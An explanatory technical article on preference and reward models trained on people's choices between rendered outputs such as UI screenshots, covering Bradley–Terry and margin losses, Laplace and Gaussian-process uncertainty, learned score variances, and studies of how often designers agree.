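# Preference models trained on people's choices between rendered outputs, and how to tell when they are guessing

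## How choices between rendered outputs train a preference model

A preference model predicts which of two outputs a person will prefer. It is trained on records of people choosing between two images, web pages, interface designs or video clips made for the same request. From many such records, the model learns to score any single output, with a higher score meaning that people are more likely to choose it. Developers use the scores to rank the output of image and code generators and to train the generators themselves. A preference model used for training is called a reward model. ImageReward and HPSv3 are examples for images.

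### From a request to a recorded choice

A code-writing language model might receive a request for the login page of a banking app. It answers the request several times, with some randomness in the sampling, to produce different HTML programs called candidates. A browser running without a visible window loads each program and takes a screenshot, called the rendered candidate, which shows the page as a person would see it. An annotator sees the request with two screenshots, A and B, side by side and picks A. The dataset gains one row containing the request, the chosen page and the rejected page. Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025) ran this sequence at Apple with 32 candidates per description in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*.

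A few candidates produce many comparisons, since four pages make six pairs. Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025), in *DesignPref*, had 20 professional designers judge the same 600 pairs of mobile screens, six pairs for each of 100 screen descriptions, which produced 12,000 choices. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) gives two practical reasons for asking people to choose between outputs instead of marking them out of ten. Choosing takes less mental effort, and people find some preferences hard to put into words. Han, Mahdavi-Amiri and colleagues (2025), in *CREward*, a model that scores how creative an image is, add that even one annotator's absolute scores can be inconsistent.

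People judge the rendered output because they can learn little from the code. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public site where visitors compare programs by two anonymous language models. In one example, the request is for a gallery website. Both programs look reasonable as source code, and a reader would struggle to pick the better one. When they run, one shows a working grid of pictures and the other falls short.

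Screenshots also leave out information, though. A screenshot of a 1280 by 800 pixel browser window omits everything below the window's lower edge unless the software captures the full page. Even a full-page screenshot shows only one state of the page. *FronTalk* (2026) gives the example of a dropdown menu whose options should update the page, which no single screenshot can confirm. *Cookie-Bench* (2026) makes the same criticism of benchmarks that score one frame. On the login page, a screenshot doesn't show whether the button does anything or whether a wrong password brings up an error message. One remedy, which *RefCraft* (2026) adopts, is to write a script for each task that scrolls, hovers, clicks and types, and take a screenshot after each step.

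Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, collected votes on 6,858 pairs of web applications from users who had tried them for one to ten minutes. They then asked off-the-shelf models to predict the votes. Gemini 3 Flash got 65.6% right from the code alone, 67.6% with a screenshot added, and 69.1% with a recording of a software agent operating the page. GPT 5.6 Luna showed no reliable gain from either. Zhuo and colleagues found similarly mixed results when they added execution results such as logs and screenshots. Qwen2.5-VL-72B rose from 58.7% to 66.2%, while InternVL3-78B fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. These are general models answering a prompt, so the figures apply only loosely to a model trained on choices. Still, they suggest that the rendered output contains information that is hard to get from the code, and that some models use it poorly.

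### From a picture to a score, and from scores to a loss

The preference model usually has two parts. An encoder, a network already trained on large collections of images and text, turns the request and the screenshot into a long list of numbers. A small head turns that list into a single score. The simplest head is a weighted sum of those numbers, the form *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) uses for text models.

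Builders differ in how much of the model they train. Han and colleagues froze the image encoder and trained only a five-layer head, using labels from another AI model rather than from people. Chi and colleagues added a single-output head to Qwen-3.5-9B, a model that accepts text and video, and fine-tuned it on 20,160 human choices. Peng and colleagues started from UIClip, which needs no separate head because its score is the similarity between the numbers for a screenshot and the numbers for a sentence such as "ui screenshot, well-designed, settings page of an e-reader". If a frozen encoder's numbers don't reflect a slight misalignment between two input fields, no head can penalise the page for it.

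The scores need a link to human choices, and the standard link is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the score gap, the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives one half. The training loss for one record is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

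$$L = -\log \sigma(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the model scores login page A at 1.2 and login page B at 0.4. The gap of 0.8 gives a predicted probability of 0.69 that a person picks A. If the annotator picked A, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the annotator picked B, which had a predicted probability of 0.31, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17.

Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, which raises the score of the chosen page and lowers the score of the rejected one. The size of the push is one minus the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. If A's score is 0.8 above B's, the model gives A a probability of 0.69, so a vote for A widens the gap with a push of 0.31 and a vote for B narrows it with a push of 0.69. The gap settles there if 69 people in 100 choose A, because the pushes cancel (69 × 0.31 = 31 × 0.69). Where there are many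 choices, the gap therefore comes to reflect how people split between the two pages. The scores' absolute values are arbitrary, since adding five to every score changes none of the probabilities.

The model scores every page with the same parameters, so a vote for A also shifts the scores of pages whose encoder outputs are similar to A's, including pages no annotator has judged.

### Where the method comes from

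In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published his law of comparative judgment, a way to derive a scale from comparisons, and applied it to weights and handwriting specimens, among other things. He assumed that a person's impression of each item fluctuates around a fixed value, so how often one item beats another indicates the distance between them. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented the logistic version in 1952, though Ernst Zermelo had already studied it in the 1920s for tournament results. Elo ratings in chess use the same curve. In all of these methods, an item's score comes from its own comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, instead trained neural networks to compute the score from the content. Their annotators watched pairs of rendered clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games,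 and typically took three to five seconds to answer. The score of a clip was the sum of the scores of its moments, and about an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Earlier work on learning from preferences had mostly used hand-coded features or much simpler settings. Because the neural network computes scores from content, it can give a score to any clip, including ones nobody has compared.

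The formula has barely changed since. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) states it for text models in the same form.

### Variants

The Bradley–Terry loss treats a narrow preference and an emphatic one alike. Peng and colleagues asked their designers for more: A much better, A better, B better or B much better, with no neutral option. They trained on these answers with a margin loss,

$$L = \max\{0,\; m - (s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}})\}$$

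where the margin m is one fixed number for "better" and another for "much better". The loss drops to zero once the chosen page leads by the margin. With the gap of 0.8 from the login example, a margin of 0.5 produces no loss and a margin of 1 produces a loss of 0.2. In models that they fitted to one designer at a time, the graded margins predicted 60.2% of that designer's unseen choices, against 57.2% with a single margin. That is a modest gain, and the strength labels are not easy to interpret, since one designer used the two milder options for 6% of pairs and another for 99.5%. The margin loss also has a cost for anyone interested in uncertainty. It orders the candidates, but nothing in it ties a gap of 0.8 to a probability of 0.69, so a probability has to come from a separate conversion.

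Ties don't fit neatly into a formula with two outcomes. Christiano and colleagues counted "equally good" as half a vote for each clip, which pulls the two scores together, and threw out pairs that the annotator could not compare. Han and colleagues let annotators declare a tie but left ties out of training, and Chi and colleagues filtered them out of their dataset. Discarding ties removes the pairs on which people were most openly undecided, so the model has less opportunity to learn what such pairs look like. Zhuo and colleagues offered both "Tie" and "Both Bad" as votes and later merged them, so a pair of excellent pages gets the same label as a pair of broken ones.

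Christiano and colleagues also adjusted the probability by assuming that the annotator answers at random 10% of the time. They reasoned that people make mistakes at some constant rate, even when the better clip is obvious. This assumption lowers the probability in the login example from 0.69 to 0.67 and caps it at 0.95, however large the gap.

A more radical change is to drop the separate scores and give the model both candidates at once. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *ReinDriveGen*, did this for cropped pictures of vehicles in generated driving videos. Their network joins the two lists of numbers in both orders, computes an output for each order, and applies the logistic function to half the difference between the outputs, so the probabilities of A over B and B over A always add up to one. They argue that training a generator on separate scores can amplify negligible differences into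 misleading signals, and that direct comparison is more robust. This may well be right, but their evidence comes from pairs they made by deliberately degrading the video, not from human choices. Direct comparison also takes more computation, since 16 candidates need 16 separate scores but 120 pairwise comparisons. The comparisons can also form a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. For web pages, *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback* (2025) also compares candidates directly, by putting both page images into one prompt for a general model.

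### Split opinion, missing data and guessing

If a trained model gives login page A a 0.52 probability of being preferred, one explanation is that people are split. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however many choices one collects because people differ or waver over a pair. Peng and colleagues show two versions of an upgrade screen that split their designers evenly, mainly because some liked the light theme and others the dark one. Login screens were among the most contested types in their data, where two designers shown the same pair of login screens agreed only about 54 to 57% of the time. Some designers also changed their own answer while deciding. For a pair like this, 0.52 is a good prediction, and more votes would only confirm it.

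The other explanation is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too few relevant choices in the training data and which more data would reduce. Chi and colleagues removed every page that failed to build from their training set, so a login page that comes up as a blank white screen resembles nothing in it. People would easily choose a working form over a blank screen, but the model's score for the blank screen is extrapolated from pages that worked. When Chi and colleagues used the model to train a generator, they added a penalty for any page that failed to build or render rather than rely on that score.

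The border between the two kinds depends on the model's input. For example, two login pages may look identical even though one has a dead button. People who click the buttons will agree on which page is better, but a model that takes only screenshots can't predict their choices better than chance. Giving the model a recording of the interaction would improve its predictions, whereas collecting more votes would not.

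Christiano and colleagues already had a rough tool for each problem. They accounted for human error by allowing for random answers. For missing data, they trained several copies of the model on different resamples of the choices and sent annotators the pairs on which the copies disagreed most. They called this selection method a crude approximation, and it made the results worse on some tasks.

A preference model is guessing when its training choices do not support its prediction, even if the prediction turns out to be correct. A guess can come with any probability. Suppose a model's training pairs were all left-to-right pages, and the winners tended to have the logo at the top left and labels to the left of the fields. The model then compares two Arabic login pages, one properly laid out from right to left and the other with the English layout left in place. It scores the English layout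 at 3.9 and the proper one at 0.4, and the formula converts the gap of 3.5 into a probability of 0.97 for the page that Arabic readers would probably reject. A pair with thousands of similar pairs in the training data could also get 0.97, because the probability depends only on the gap between the scores and not on how many similar choices the model was trained on.

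## What the mathematics says about a model's certainty

The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the score gap, so one number has to represent both whether people agree on a pair and, separately, whether the training data contain choices on similar pairs. An ordinary model may output the following in each of the four possible cases.

| | Training choices cover similar pairs | Training choices do not cover similar pairs |
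|---|---|---|
| People agree | Close to 0 or 1, on the side people choose | Any value, including 0.95 for the page people reject |
| People split | Close to 0.5 | Any value, including 0.95 for either page |

When the training choices include no similar pairs, the gap between the two outputs' scores comes from parameters fitted to other pairs. A developer who flags every prediction between 0.4 and 0.6 as a guess will therefore flag many well-founded predictions about pairs that people disagree on, and will miss the confident guesses.

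Even with plentiful data, the probability doesn't show where the randomness in people's choices comes from. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the same formula follows whether annotators' scores fluctuate or the scores are fixed and the comparison itself has a random element. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives it by assuming that the difference in quality follows a logistic distribution centred on the score gap. All three assumptions give the same probabilities, so a good fit to the choices doesn't show which one is correct.

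### Choices fix gaps, not scores

People's choices don't determine the absolute level of the scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the training loss unchanged. For generated designs, the constant can also differ between requests, because both candidates in a pair usually answer the same request. For example, adding five to the score of every login page and nothing to the score of any gallery page would leave the loss the same. If a login page scores 3 and a gallery page scores 2, the choices alone give no reason to call the login page better.

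Adding a constant to all of a model's scores doesn't change its predictions, but it can distort measures of uncertainty. Suppose one copy of a model scores two pages at 1.2 and 0.4, and another scores them at 6.2 and 5.4. The difference is 0.8 in each case, so both copies predict the same choice with the same probability. Yet the standard deviation of the first page's score across the copies is 3.5, which looks like serious disagreement. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for text models, adds a penalty during training that pulls the scores towards zero. According to the paper, arbitrary constants can inflate the standard deviations without this penalty.

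### The Laplace approximation for a linear head

The encoder turns each candidate into a list of numbers, z, and a linear head computes a weighted sum of them, wᵀz, as the candidate's score. The gap between the scores of A and B is wᵀd, where d is the difference between their two lists. An ordinary model keeps only the best-fitting weights. The Laplace approximation also measures how far the weights could move before they fitted the choices noticeably worse.

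It starts from a prior, an assumption about the weights before any choices come in. The usual prior is a bell curve around zero for each weight, with precision λ (one divided by the variance). Fitting the model then means minimising

$$J(w) = -\sum_i \log \sigma(w^\top d_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

where dᵢ is the feature difference between the chosen and the rejected candidate in training pair i. Call the minimum ŵ. The slope of J is zero there, so close to ŵ the function depends on its curvature, which comes from differentiating twice:

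$$H = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, d_i d_i^\top + \lambda I$$

with pᵢ the fitted probability for pair i and I the identity matrix. Near the minimum, J is roughly J(ŵ) + ½(w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ). The plausibility of any weights given the data is proportional to e to the power −J, and the exponential of a negative quadratic is a bell curve. The weights therefore follow, approximately, a Gaussian distribution with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹. The gap for a new pair is a weighted sum of those weights, so it is Gaussian too, with mean ŵᵀd and standard deviation

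$$\text{sd}(\text{gap}) = \sqrt{d^\top H^{-1} d}$$

Each training pair adds to H only along its own feature difference. Pairs that differ in contrast reduce the uncertainty in the contrast weight, but they can't reduce it for a feature that never differed within a pair. The amount each pair adds is proportional to pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is 0.25 for an even split and 0.0475 at a probability of 0.95, so a choice the model already predicts with probability 0.95 adds about a fifth as much as an evenly split one.

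To get a single probability that allows for the width, one averages the logistic function over the bell curve. A standard approximation is

$$\bar{p} \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{\hat w^\top d}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right)$$

where v is the variance of the gap. A wide gap distribution pulls the probability towards one half.

### A worked example with contrast and density

Take an encoder that outputs only two numbers for a page: its contrast and its density, meaning how much content it packs in. The training data hold 100 pairs. In every pair the two pages differ by one unit of contrast and have the same density, and in 83 of them the annotator picked the page with more contrast. The prior precision is 1. Setting the slope of J to zero gives an equation for the contrast weight:

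$$83 - 100\,\sigma(w) - w = 0$$

The fitted contrast weight is about 1.48, slightly below the 1.59 that the data alone would give. The density weight stays at zero because the choices provide no information about it. The fitted probability for each training pair is 0.815, so H has entries of 100 × 0.815 × 0.185 + 1 = 16.1 for contrast and 1 for density, with zeros elsewhere.

Now the model meets two new pairs.

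| | Pages differ by 2 in contrast | Pages differ by 2 in contrast and 3 in density |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap | 2.97 | 2.97 |
| Plain probability | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Variance of the gap | 4/16.1 = 0.25 | 4/16.1 + 9/1 = 9.25 |
| Standard deviation | 0.50 | 3.04 |
| Averaged probability | 0.94 | 0.80 |

An ordinary model would give a probability of 0.95 for both pairs. For the pair that differs only in contrast, a 95% range for the gap corresponds to probabilities between 0.88 and 0.98. For the pair that also differs in density, the range runs from 0.05 to 0.9999, and there is about a 16% chance that the true gap favours the other page.

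Averaging helps, but the resulting probability doesn't show whether the model lacks data. A probability of 0.80 could come from a pair with few similar training choices, or from one with thousands on which four people in five agree. The standard deviation reflects the missing data, so it must be reported with the probability.

More data of the same kind would hardly help either. With 10,000 contrast-only pairs instead of 100, the standard deviation for the mixed pair would fall from 3.04 to 3.00. An extra 100 pairs that differed only in density, by one unit, would lower it to 0.77 if people split evenly on them.

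The standard deviation of 3.04 is hardly a measurement, because it comes almost entirely from the prior, which the developer chose. With the same training choices, a prior precision of 100 on density would have given a standard deviation of 0.58 and an averaged probability of 0.94, while a precision of 0.01 would have given 30 and 0.54. The formula correctly identifies density as the direction with no data, but how worrying that is depends on an assumption about how strongly people might care about density.

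Real encoders output hundreds or thousands of numbers, which makes the prior more important. One thousand choices can narrow the model's uncertainty along at most one thousand directions. If the encoder outputs four thousand numbers, the uncertainty stays as wide as the prior along at least three thousand directions, and almost any new pair will differ a little along many of them.

In practice, the curvature matrix for all of a large model's parameters is usually too big to compute, so developers apply the approximation to the head or to a small set of added parameters and treat the rest as known. *RewardUQ* also follows earlier work in dropping the factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so that updating H takes less computation as new choices arrive. In the example, that would shrink the contrast-only standard deviation from 0.50 to 0.20 and leave the other at about 3.0. The two pairs stay in the same order,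 but the numbers are no longer literally standard deviations.

### Uncertain scores with a well-known gap

The same formula works for a single score, with the page's own features z in place of the difference d. A single score can be much less certain than the difference between two scores. For example, suppose two pages both have density 3, but their contrasts are 3 and 1. The high-contrast page scores 4.45 with a standard deviation of 3.09, and the low-contrast page scores 1.48 with a standard deviation of 3.01. Their 95% intervals, −1.6 to 10.5 and −4.4 to 7.4, mostly overlap. But the pages differ only in contrast, by two units, so the difference between their scores is 2.97 with a standard deviation of 0.50, the same as for the first pair in the table.

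The overlap is misleading because the two scores share an error. If the true density weight is 1 rather than 0, both scores rise by 3 and the gap between them doesn't change. The variance of the gap is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance. Here the covariance term cancels nearly all of the sum, leaving 9.56 + 9.06 − 2 × 9.19 = 0.25, up to rounding.

*RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident only when the intervals around the two individual scores don't overlap. It also bounds the preference probability by pairing the top of one interval with the bottom of the other. For the two dense pages, this would give a range from 0.0001 to almost exactly 1, whereas the uncertainty in the gap between the scores gives 0.88 to 0.98. When the intervals don't overlap, the gap is also clear, because its standard deviation can never exceed the sum of the two scores' standard deviations.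 But the rule labels some well-supported predictions "unconfident". These will tend to be comparisons between two unusual designs that resemble each other, as candidates generated for one unusual request are likely to do.

### Gaussian-process preference learning

With a linear head, each extra unit of contrast always adds the same amount to the score. Gaussian-process preference learning doesn't require this. It puts a prior directly on the scores, under which the scores of any set of designs jointly follow a Gaussian distribution. The kernel k(u, v) is the covariance between the scores of designs u and v. Many kernels are largest for similar designs and fall towards zero as the designs become less alike, so a choice about one page shifts the predicted scores of similar pages and has little effect on the rest.

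Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, build on a 2005 method by Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani. The probability that people prefer u to v is Φ(f(u) − f(v)), where f is the unknown score function and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same shape as the logistic one. Only the difference enters the formula, so Houlsby and colleagues define g(u, v) = f(u) − f(v) and do all the inference on g. The covariance between two gaps follows from the kernel on single designs:

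$$k_{\text{pref}}\big((u,v),(u',v')\big) = k(u,u') + k(v,v') - k(u,v') - k(v,u')$$

Swapping u and v reverses the sign of the gap, so the probabilities of the two outcomes always add up to one.

Before any data, the gap in appeal between designs u and v has variance k(u,u) + k(v,v) − 2k(u,v). If the kernel is 1 for a design paired with itself and 0 for two unrelated designs, the gap between unrelated designs has a standard deviation of 1.41. For two near-copies with a kernel value of 0.995, the standard deviation is only 0.10. The model therefore predicts a near-tie between near-copies with high confidence, even when it has seen no relevant choices. This is sensible as long as designs with similar features have similar appeal. It would be wrong for two checkout pages that differ only in whether the total is legible, if that difference barely changes the features.

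If both designs in a new pair are far from everything in the training data, their covariances with the training pairs vanish and the Gaussian process's prediction returns to the prior, with a gap of zero, a wide standard deviation and a probability of one half. The linear head, by contrast, kept its gap of 2.97 in the density example. With the kernel uᵀv/λ, the Gaussian process becomes the linear head, except that it uses Φ instead of σ. The choice of kernel is therefore an assumption about how taste carries over from familiar designs to unfamiliar ones, and neither kernel's assumption is obviously right. For example, people who like contrast on login pages may well like it on posters, which would favour the linear kernel.

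The exact answer has no closed form, so Houlsby and colleagues use Gaussian approximations, such as Laplace's. The standard computation also grows with the cube of the number of training pairs, so a million choices would need further shortcuts.

### Splitting entropy into disagreement and doubt

Houlsby and colleagues also give a way to separate a contested pair from an unfamiliar one. It uses entropy, which measures how open a yes-or-no outcome is:

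$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Even odds have an entropy of 1 bit, and a probability of 0.95 has 0.29 bits. Suppose there are many plausible versions of the model, either draws from the Laplace bell curve or the members of an ensemble, and each gives its own probability p. Then

$$\text{mutual information} = h(\text{mean of } p) - \text{mean of } h(p)$$

The first term is the total uncertainty about the next vote. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if we knew which version of the model was right, and it corresponds to disagreement among people. The difference between them is the epistemic uncertainty, which is how much we should expect to learn about the model's parameters from one more vote on this pair.

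If all four members of an ensemble give 0.5, the entropy of their mean and their average entropy are both 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0. If they instead give 0.05, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95, the mean is still 0.5 and its entropy is still 1 bit, but each member's entropy is only 0.29 bits, so the mutual information is 0.71 bits. The mean alone can't distinguish these two cases. In the worked example, the mutual information is about 0.01 bits for the pair that differs only in contrast and 0.35 bits for the pair that also differs in density.

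Houlsby and colleagues originally used mutual information to decide which pairs to send to annotators. They criticise the simpler policy of picking the pairs with the highest total entropy, because it can keep choosing inherently noisy pairs. For interface designs, that policy might repeatedly select comparisons between light and dark themes. Selecting by mutual information would favour the Arabic login pages if the plausible versions of the model disagree about them.

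That proviso matters. Suppose four copies of the linear head all start with a density weight of zero, and training never moves it because no pair differs in density. All four give 0.95 for the mixed pair, so the mutual information is zero, even though the training data contain no evidence about density. *RewardUQ* trains small heads on a frozen encoder and penalises each one for moving away from its own random starting values, so that the heads stay different where the data don't constrain them. How much they differ there depends on how widely the developer spread the starting values, so it is as much a matter of choice as the Laplace prior was.

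### Models that output a mean and a variance

The methods so far assume that each design has one true score, which the model estimates imperfectly. *RewardUQ* states that, under this assumption, the logistic formula accounts for all disagreement between people, and uncertainty about the scores is purely epistemic. Another family of models represents each score as a distribution.

HPSv3 does this for images. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, use a vision-language model whose final layers output two numbers per image, a mean μ and a standard deviation, written τ here to keep it apart from the logistic function σ. The probability of choosing A over B averages over all the scores that the two images might have:

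$$P(A \succ B) = \iint \sigma(s_A - s_B)\, \mathcal{N}(s_A \mid \mu_A, \tau_A^2)\, \mathcal{N}(s_B \mid \mu_B, \tau_B^2)\, ds_A\, ds_B$$

The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice. The integral comes from *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* by Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), who developed it for text and call their model PURM. The difference between two independent Gaussian scores is Gaussian with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance τ_A² + τ_B², so they simplify the integral to an average over the gap between the scores and estimate that average from random draws.

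This is the same calculation as the averaged probability in the worked example, but the width is obtained differently. In the Laplace approximation, the width comes from H, which grows with every relevant training pair. In HPSv3, the network computes the width, τ, from the features of the image, just as it computes μ, and no term in the loss measures how many choices support either number.

### Whether choices can teach a variance

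In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) describe URM, a model for text that also outputs a mean and a standard deviation, but learns them from ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and coherence, not from choices. They argue that an ordinary head, which maps its input to a single number, cannot capture any uncertainty, and Sun and colleagues say much the same. This argument covers only heads with a single output, so it is consistent with PURM's likelihood, which allows Bradley–Terry training to produce a variance.

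The argument goes too far as a statement about single-output heads. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley–Terry model does represent split opinion, by shrinking the gap between two scores until the probability matches the split. But it cannot distinguish a bland design from a polarising one. Suppose a bland page and a polarising page both have a mean score of 0, with standard deviations of 0 and 3. People choosing between them split evenly, so a Bradley–Terry model must give the two pages equal scores. A page that reliably scores 2 beats the bland page 88% of the time but the polarising page only 72% of the time. Equal scores cannot reproduce both figures, but a model with variances can. Choices therefore contain some information about spread, and PURM's likelihood is a legitimate way to extract it.

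Comparing a single pair of designs gives only one proportion. If 70 people in 100 choose A, the result fits a gap of 0.85 with no spread, a gap of 1 with a spread of 1, and a gap of 2 with a spread of about 3.4. Separating the mean from the variance requires comparing the same design with several others. The dataset behind HPSv3 holds 1.17 million comparisons over 1.08 million images, so each image appears only about twice on average, and the model has to rely on comparisons of other images with similar features.

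Fang and colleagues prove a stronger negative result for a closely related model. In theirs, all the randomness comes from the Gaussian scores, with no logistic step on top:

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\tau_A^2 + \tau_B^2}}\right)$$

Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number leaves the choice probabilities here unchanged, so choices alone cannot determine their scale. The proof doesn't apply unchanged to PURM and HPSv3, because the logistic function in their integral has a fixed width that sets a unit. With a gap of 1 and a combined spread of 1, the probability is 0.70, and doubling both raises it to 0.78. The scale is identifiable in theory but only weakly identifiable in practice, because the fixed unit hardly matters when the spreads are large. A gap of 10 with a spread of 10 and a gap of 20 with a spread of 20 both give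 about 0.84.

As a remedy, Fang and colleagues propose adding two absolute labels per candidate, saying whether it clears a low bar and a high bar. With bars at 0 and 2, if 84% of judgements place a page above the low bar and half place it above the high one, its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is about 2. If 98% place it above the low bar and half above the high one, the mean is still 2 but the standard deviation is about 1. The two proportions therefore determine both the mean and the standard deviation. The proof is sound, but the experiments use only text, and their labels come from other reward models or from language models acting as judges. The resulting variance partly reflects how those judges score, which may differ from how people disagree.

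### What the learned variance measures

Sun and colleagues say that during training, their variance falls for pairs that the model predicts correctly and rises for pairs that it gets wrong. For example, with a gap of 2 and no spread, a vote against the prediction gives a loss of 2.13 and a vote in favour gives a loss of 0.13. A spread of 3 lowers the first loss to 1.26 and raises the second to 0.33, so it reduces the total loss if enough votes go against the prediction.

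The learned variance therefore reflects how often people's choices in the training data went against the model's predictions for similar designs. Disagreement between people raises it, as do careless annotators and an encoder that fails to capture what people were looking at. A shortage of data does not raise it, because pairs that nobody compared cannot contradict a prediction. For an unfamiliar design, both τ and μ are extrapolations.

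Two experiments by Sun and colleagues don't necessarily contradict this, because their uncertainty measure wasn't τ. They found the raw standard deviation unsatisfactory and instead used the average overlap between a response's score distribution and those of many other responses. This overlap rose with contradictory labels and was higher on unfamiliar kinds of text, but it depends on the means as well as the spreads. If two distributions both have a standard deviation of 1, their overlap on this scale is 0.61 when their means are 0 and 2, and 0.97 when their means are 0 and 0.5. Reversing the labels on up to half of the training pairs pulls the means together in any Bradley–Terry model, and reversing more than half pushes them apart again, so the reported rise and fall could occur even if τ had learned nothing. The overlap also compares scores for responses to different requests, and the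 choices don't determine how high those scores are relative to each other.

Lou and colleagues report that URM's variance is much larger on unfamiliar inputs, but they list only three multiplication problems and three ordinary requests as examples, which is thin evidence for a general claim. Their appendix shows that the meaning of the variance depends on the loss. With maximum likelihood, the standard deviation settles near the actual spread of the ratings. With a squared-error loss on scores drawn at random from the model's own distribution, which has mean μ and standard deviation τ, the expected loss for a rating R is (μ − R)² + τ², so the best standard deviation is zero for every input. In their training runs it shrank to about 0.01. They interpret what remains as a sign of the model's familiarity with the input. That may be so, but since the optimum is always zero, what remains would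 partly reflect when training stopped.

HPSv3's training data limits how much its variance can reflect disagreement between people, even though the formula allows for it. Ma and colleagues collected 9 to 19 judgements per annotated pair. Of these pairs, they trained only on those where annotator confidence exceeded 95%. Contested pairs could still enter through the Midjourney data, which uses individual users' choices. The paper reports slightly higher accuracy with the new loss, but this doesn't establish what τ measures, since accuracy depends only on which image the model ranks higher.

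### When an unfamiliar design gets familiar features

Every formula in this section uses the encoder's output. If the encoder gives an unfamiliar design the same numbers as a familiar one, the feature difference d is the same, and so are the Laplace gap and its standard deviation. The distance between the two designs in the Gaussian-process kernel is zero. Each head in an ensemble on that encoder receives the same input for both designs, so the heads agree as closely on the unfamiliar design as on the familiar one. A network with a variance output also computes the same τ for both.

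If the encoder in the worked example left density out of its output and kept everything else, the pair that differed by 2 in contrast and 3 in density would appear to differ only in contrast. Its standard deviation would drop from 3.04 to 0.50 and its averaged probability would rise from 0.80 to 0.94, even though the pages and the training choices were the same.

Ordinary preprocessing can have this effect. Ma and colleagues resize training images to 448 pixels, which is reasonable for judging pictures. But a web page 1,280 pixels wide would shrink to about a third of its size, and a two-pixel misalignment between form fields would become less than one pixel. Small print would blur into grey texture in any script. Two Arabic login pages, one with sensible labels and one with nonsense, might become almost identical inputs, and the model's confidence in a tie would then not reflect anything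 an Arabic reader cares about.

Training the encoder along with the head removes the dependence on fixed features, and *RewardUQ* found that methods built on a frozen encoder were more sensitive to the choice of starting model. But training on choices favors only features that help predict those choices. If density never differed within a training pair, nothing in the loss preserves density in the encoder's output. If the encoder loses that information, an uncertainty measure computed from its output cannot recover it.

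## Studies of how often people agree

To find out whether people really split on a pair, researchers show it to many people and measure the agreement rate, the probability that two of them choose the same candidate. If a share p of people choose A, two people drawn at random both choose A with probability p² and both choose B with probability (1 − p)², so

$$\text{agreement rate} = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

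Two people drawn at random from the same group are expected to agree at a rate of 1 if the group is unanimous about a pair of outputs, 0.58 if it splits 70–30 and 0.5 if it splits evenly. The expected rate can't fall below 0.5.

### Twenty designers and 600 pairs

For the DesignPref dataset, Peng and colleagues had 20 designers judge the same 600 pairs of mobile screens, so agreement between designers can be calculated directly. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the code for the screens, and each designer had at least a year of professional experience. On average, two designers agreed on 62.4% of the pairs.

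Much of that agreement would happen anyway, because two people tossing coins agree half the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

An alpha of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The designers chose screen A in 48.8% of judgements and screen B in 51.2%, so randomly paired votes would differ about half the time. The designers actually disagreed 37.6% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.376/0.5 = 0.248. When people choose two options about equally often, alpha is about twice the agreement rate minus one.

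The designers agreed even less on how strong their preferences were. Pairs of designers chose the same one of four answers 38.6% of the time, with an alpha of 0.104. This alpha is somewhat strict, because the reported numbers fit the version for unordered categories, which treats "A better" versus "A much better" as just as large a disagreement as "A much better" versus "B much better".

Each designer judged 600 pairs in about 90 minutes, or nine seconds a pair, and haste may have lowered agreement. A slower study suggests that haste is not the main cause of the disagreement. In *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (2026), 17 people with design backgrounds compared working websites that one model had built from the same prompt, and chose the more usable site. They spent 55 seconds on each pair and clicked four or five times. Alpha was 0.308,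 which corresponds to about 65% agreement if each side received half of all votes. People were still not close to consensus with the extra time, though the question and the material also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time.

### What the designers disagreed about

Agreement varied by type of screen, from 72% for forms to 66 to 68% for lists, phone dialers and search screens, and 54 to 57% for terms pages, camera screens, media players and login screens. Designers also tended to answer "much better" more often for the types they agreed on more (a correlation of 0.77 across 20 types). Peng and colleagues suggest that designers agree more readily on structured layouts with one clear main action. But the study had 100 screen descriptions, or about five per type, so small differences between types mean little.

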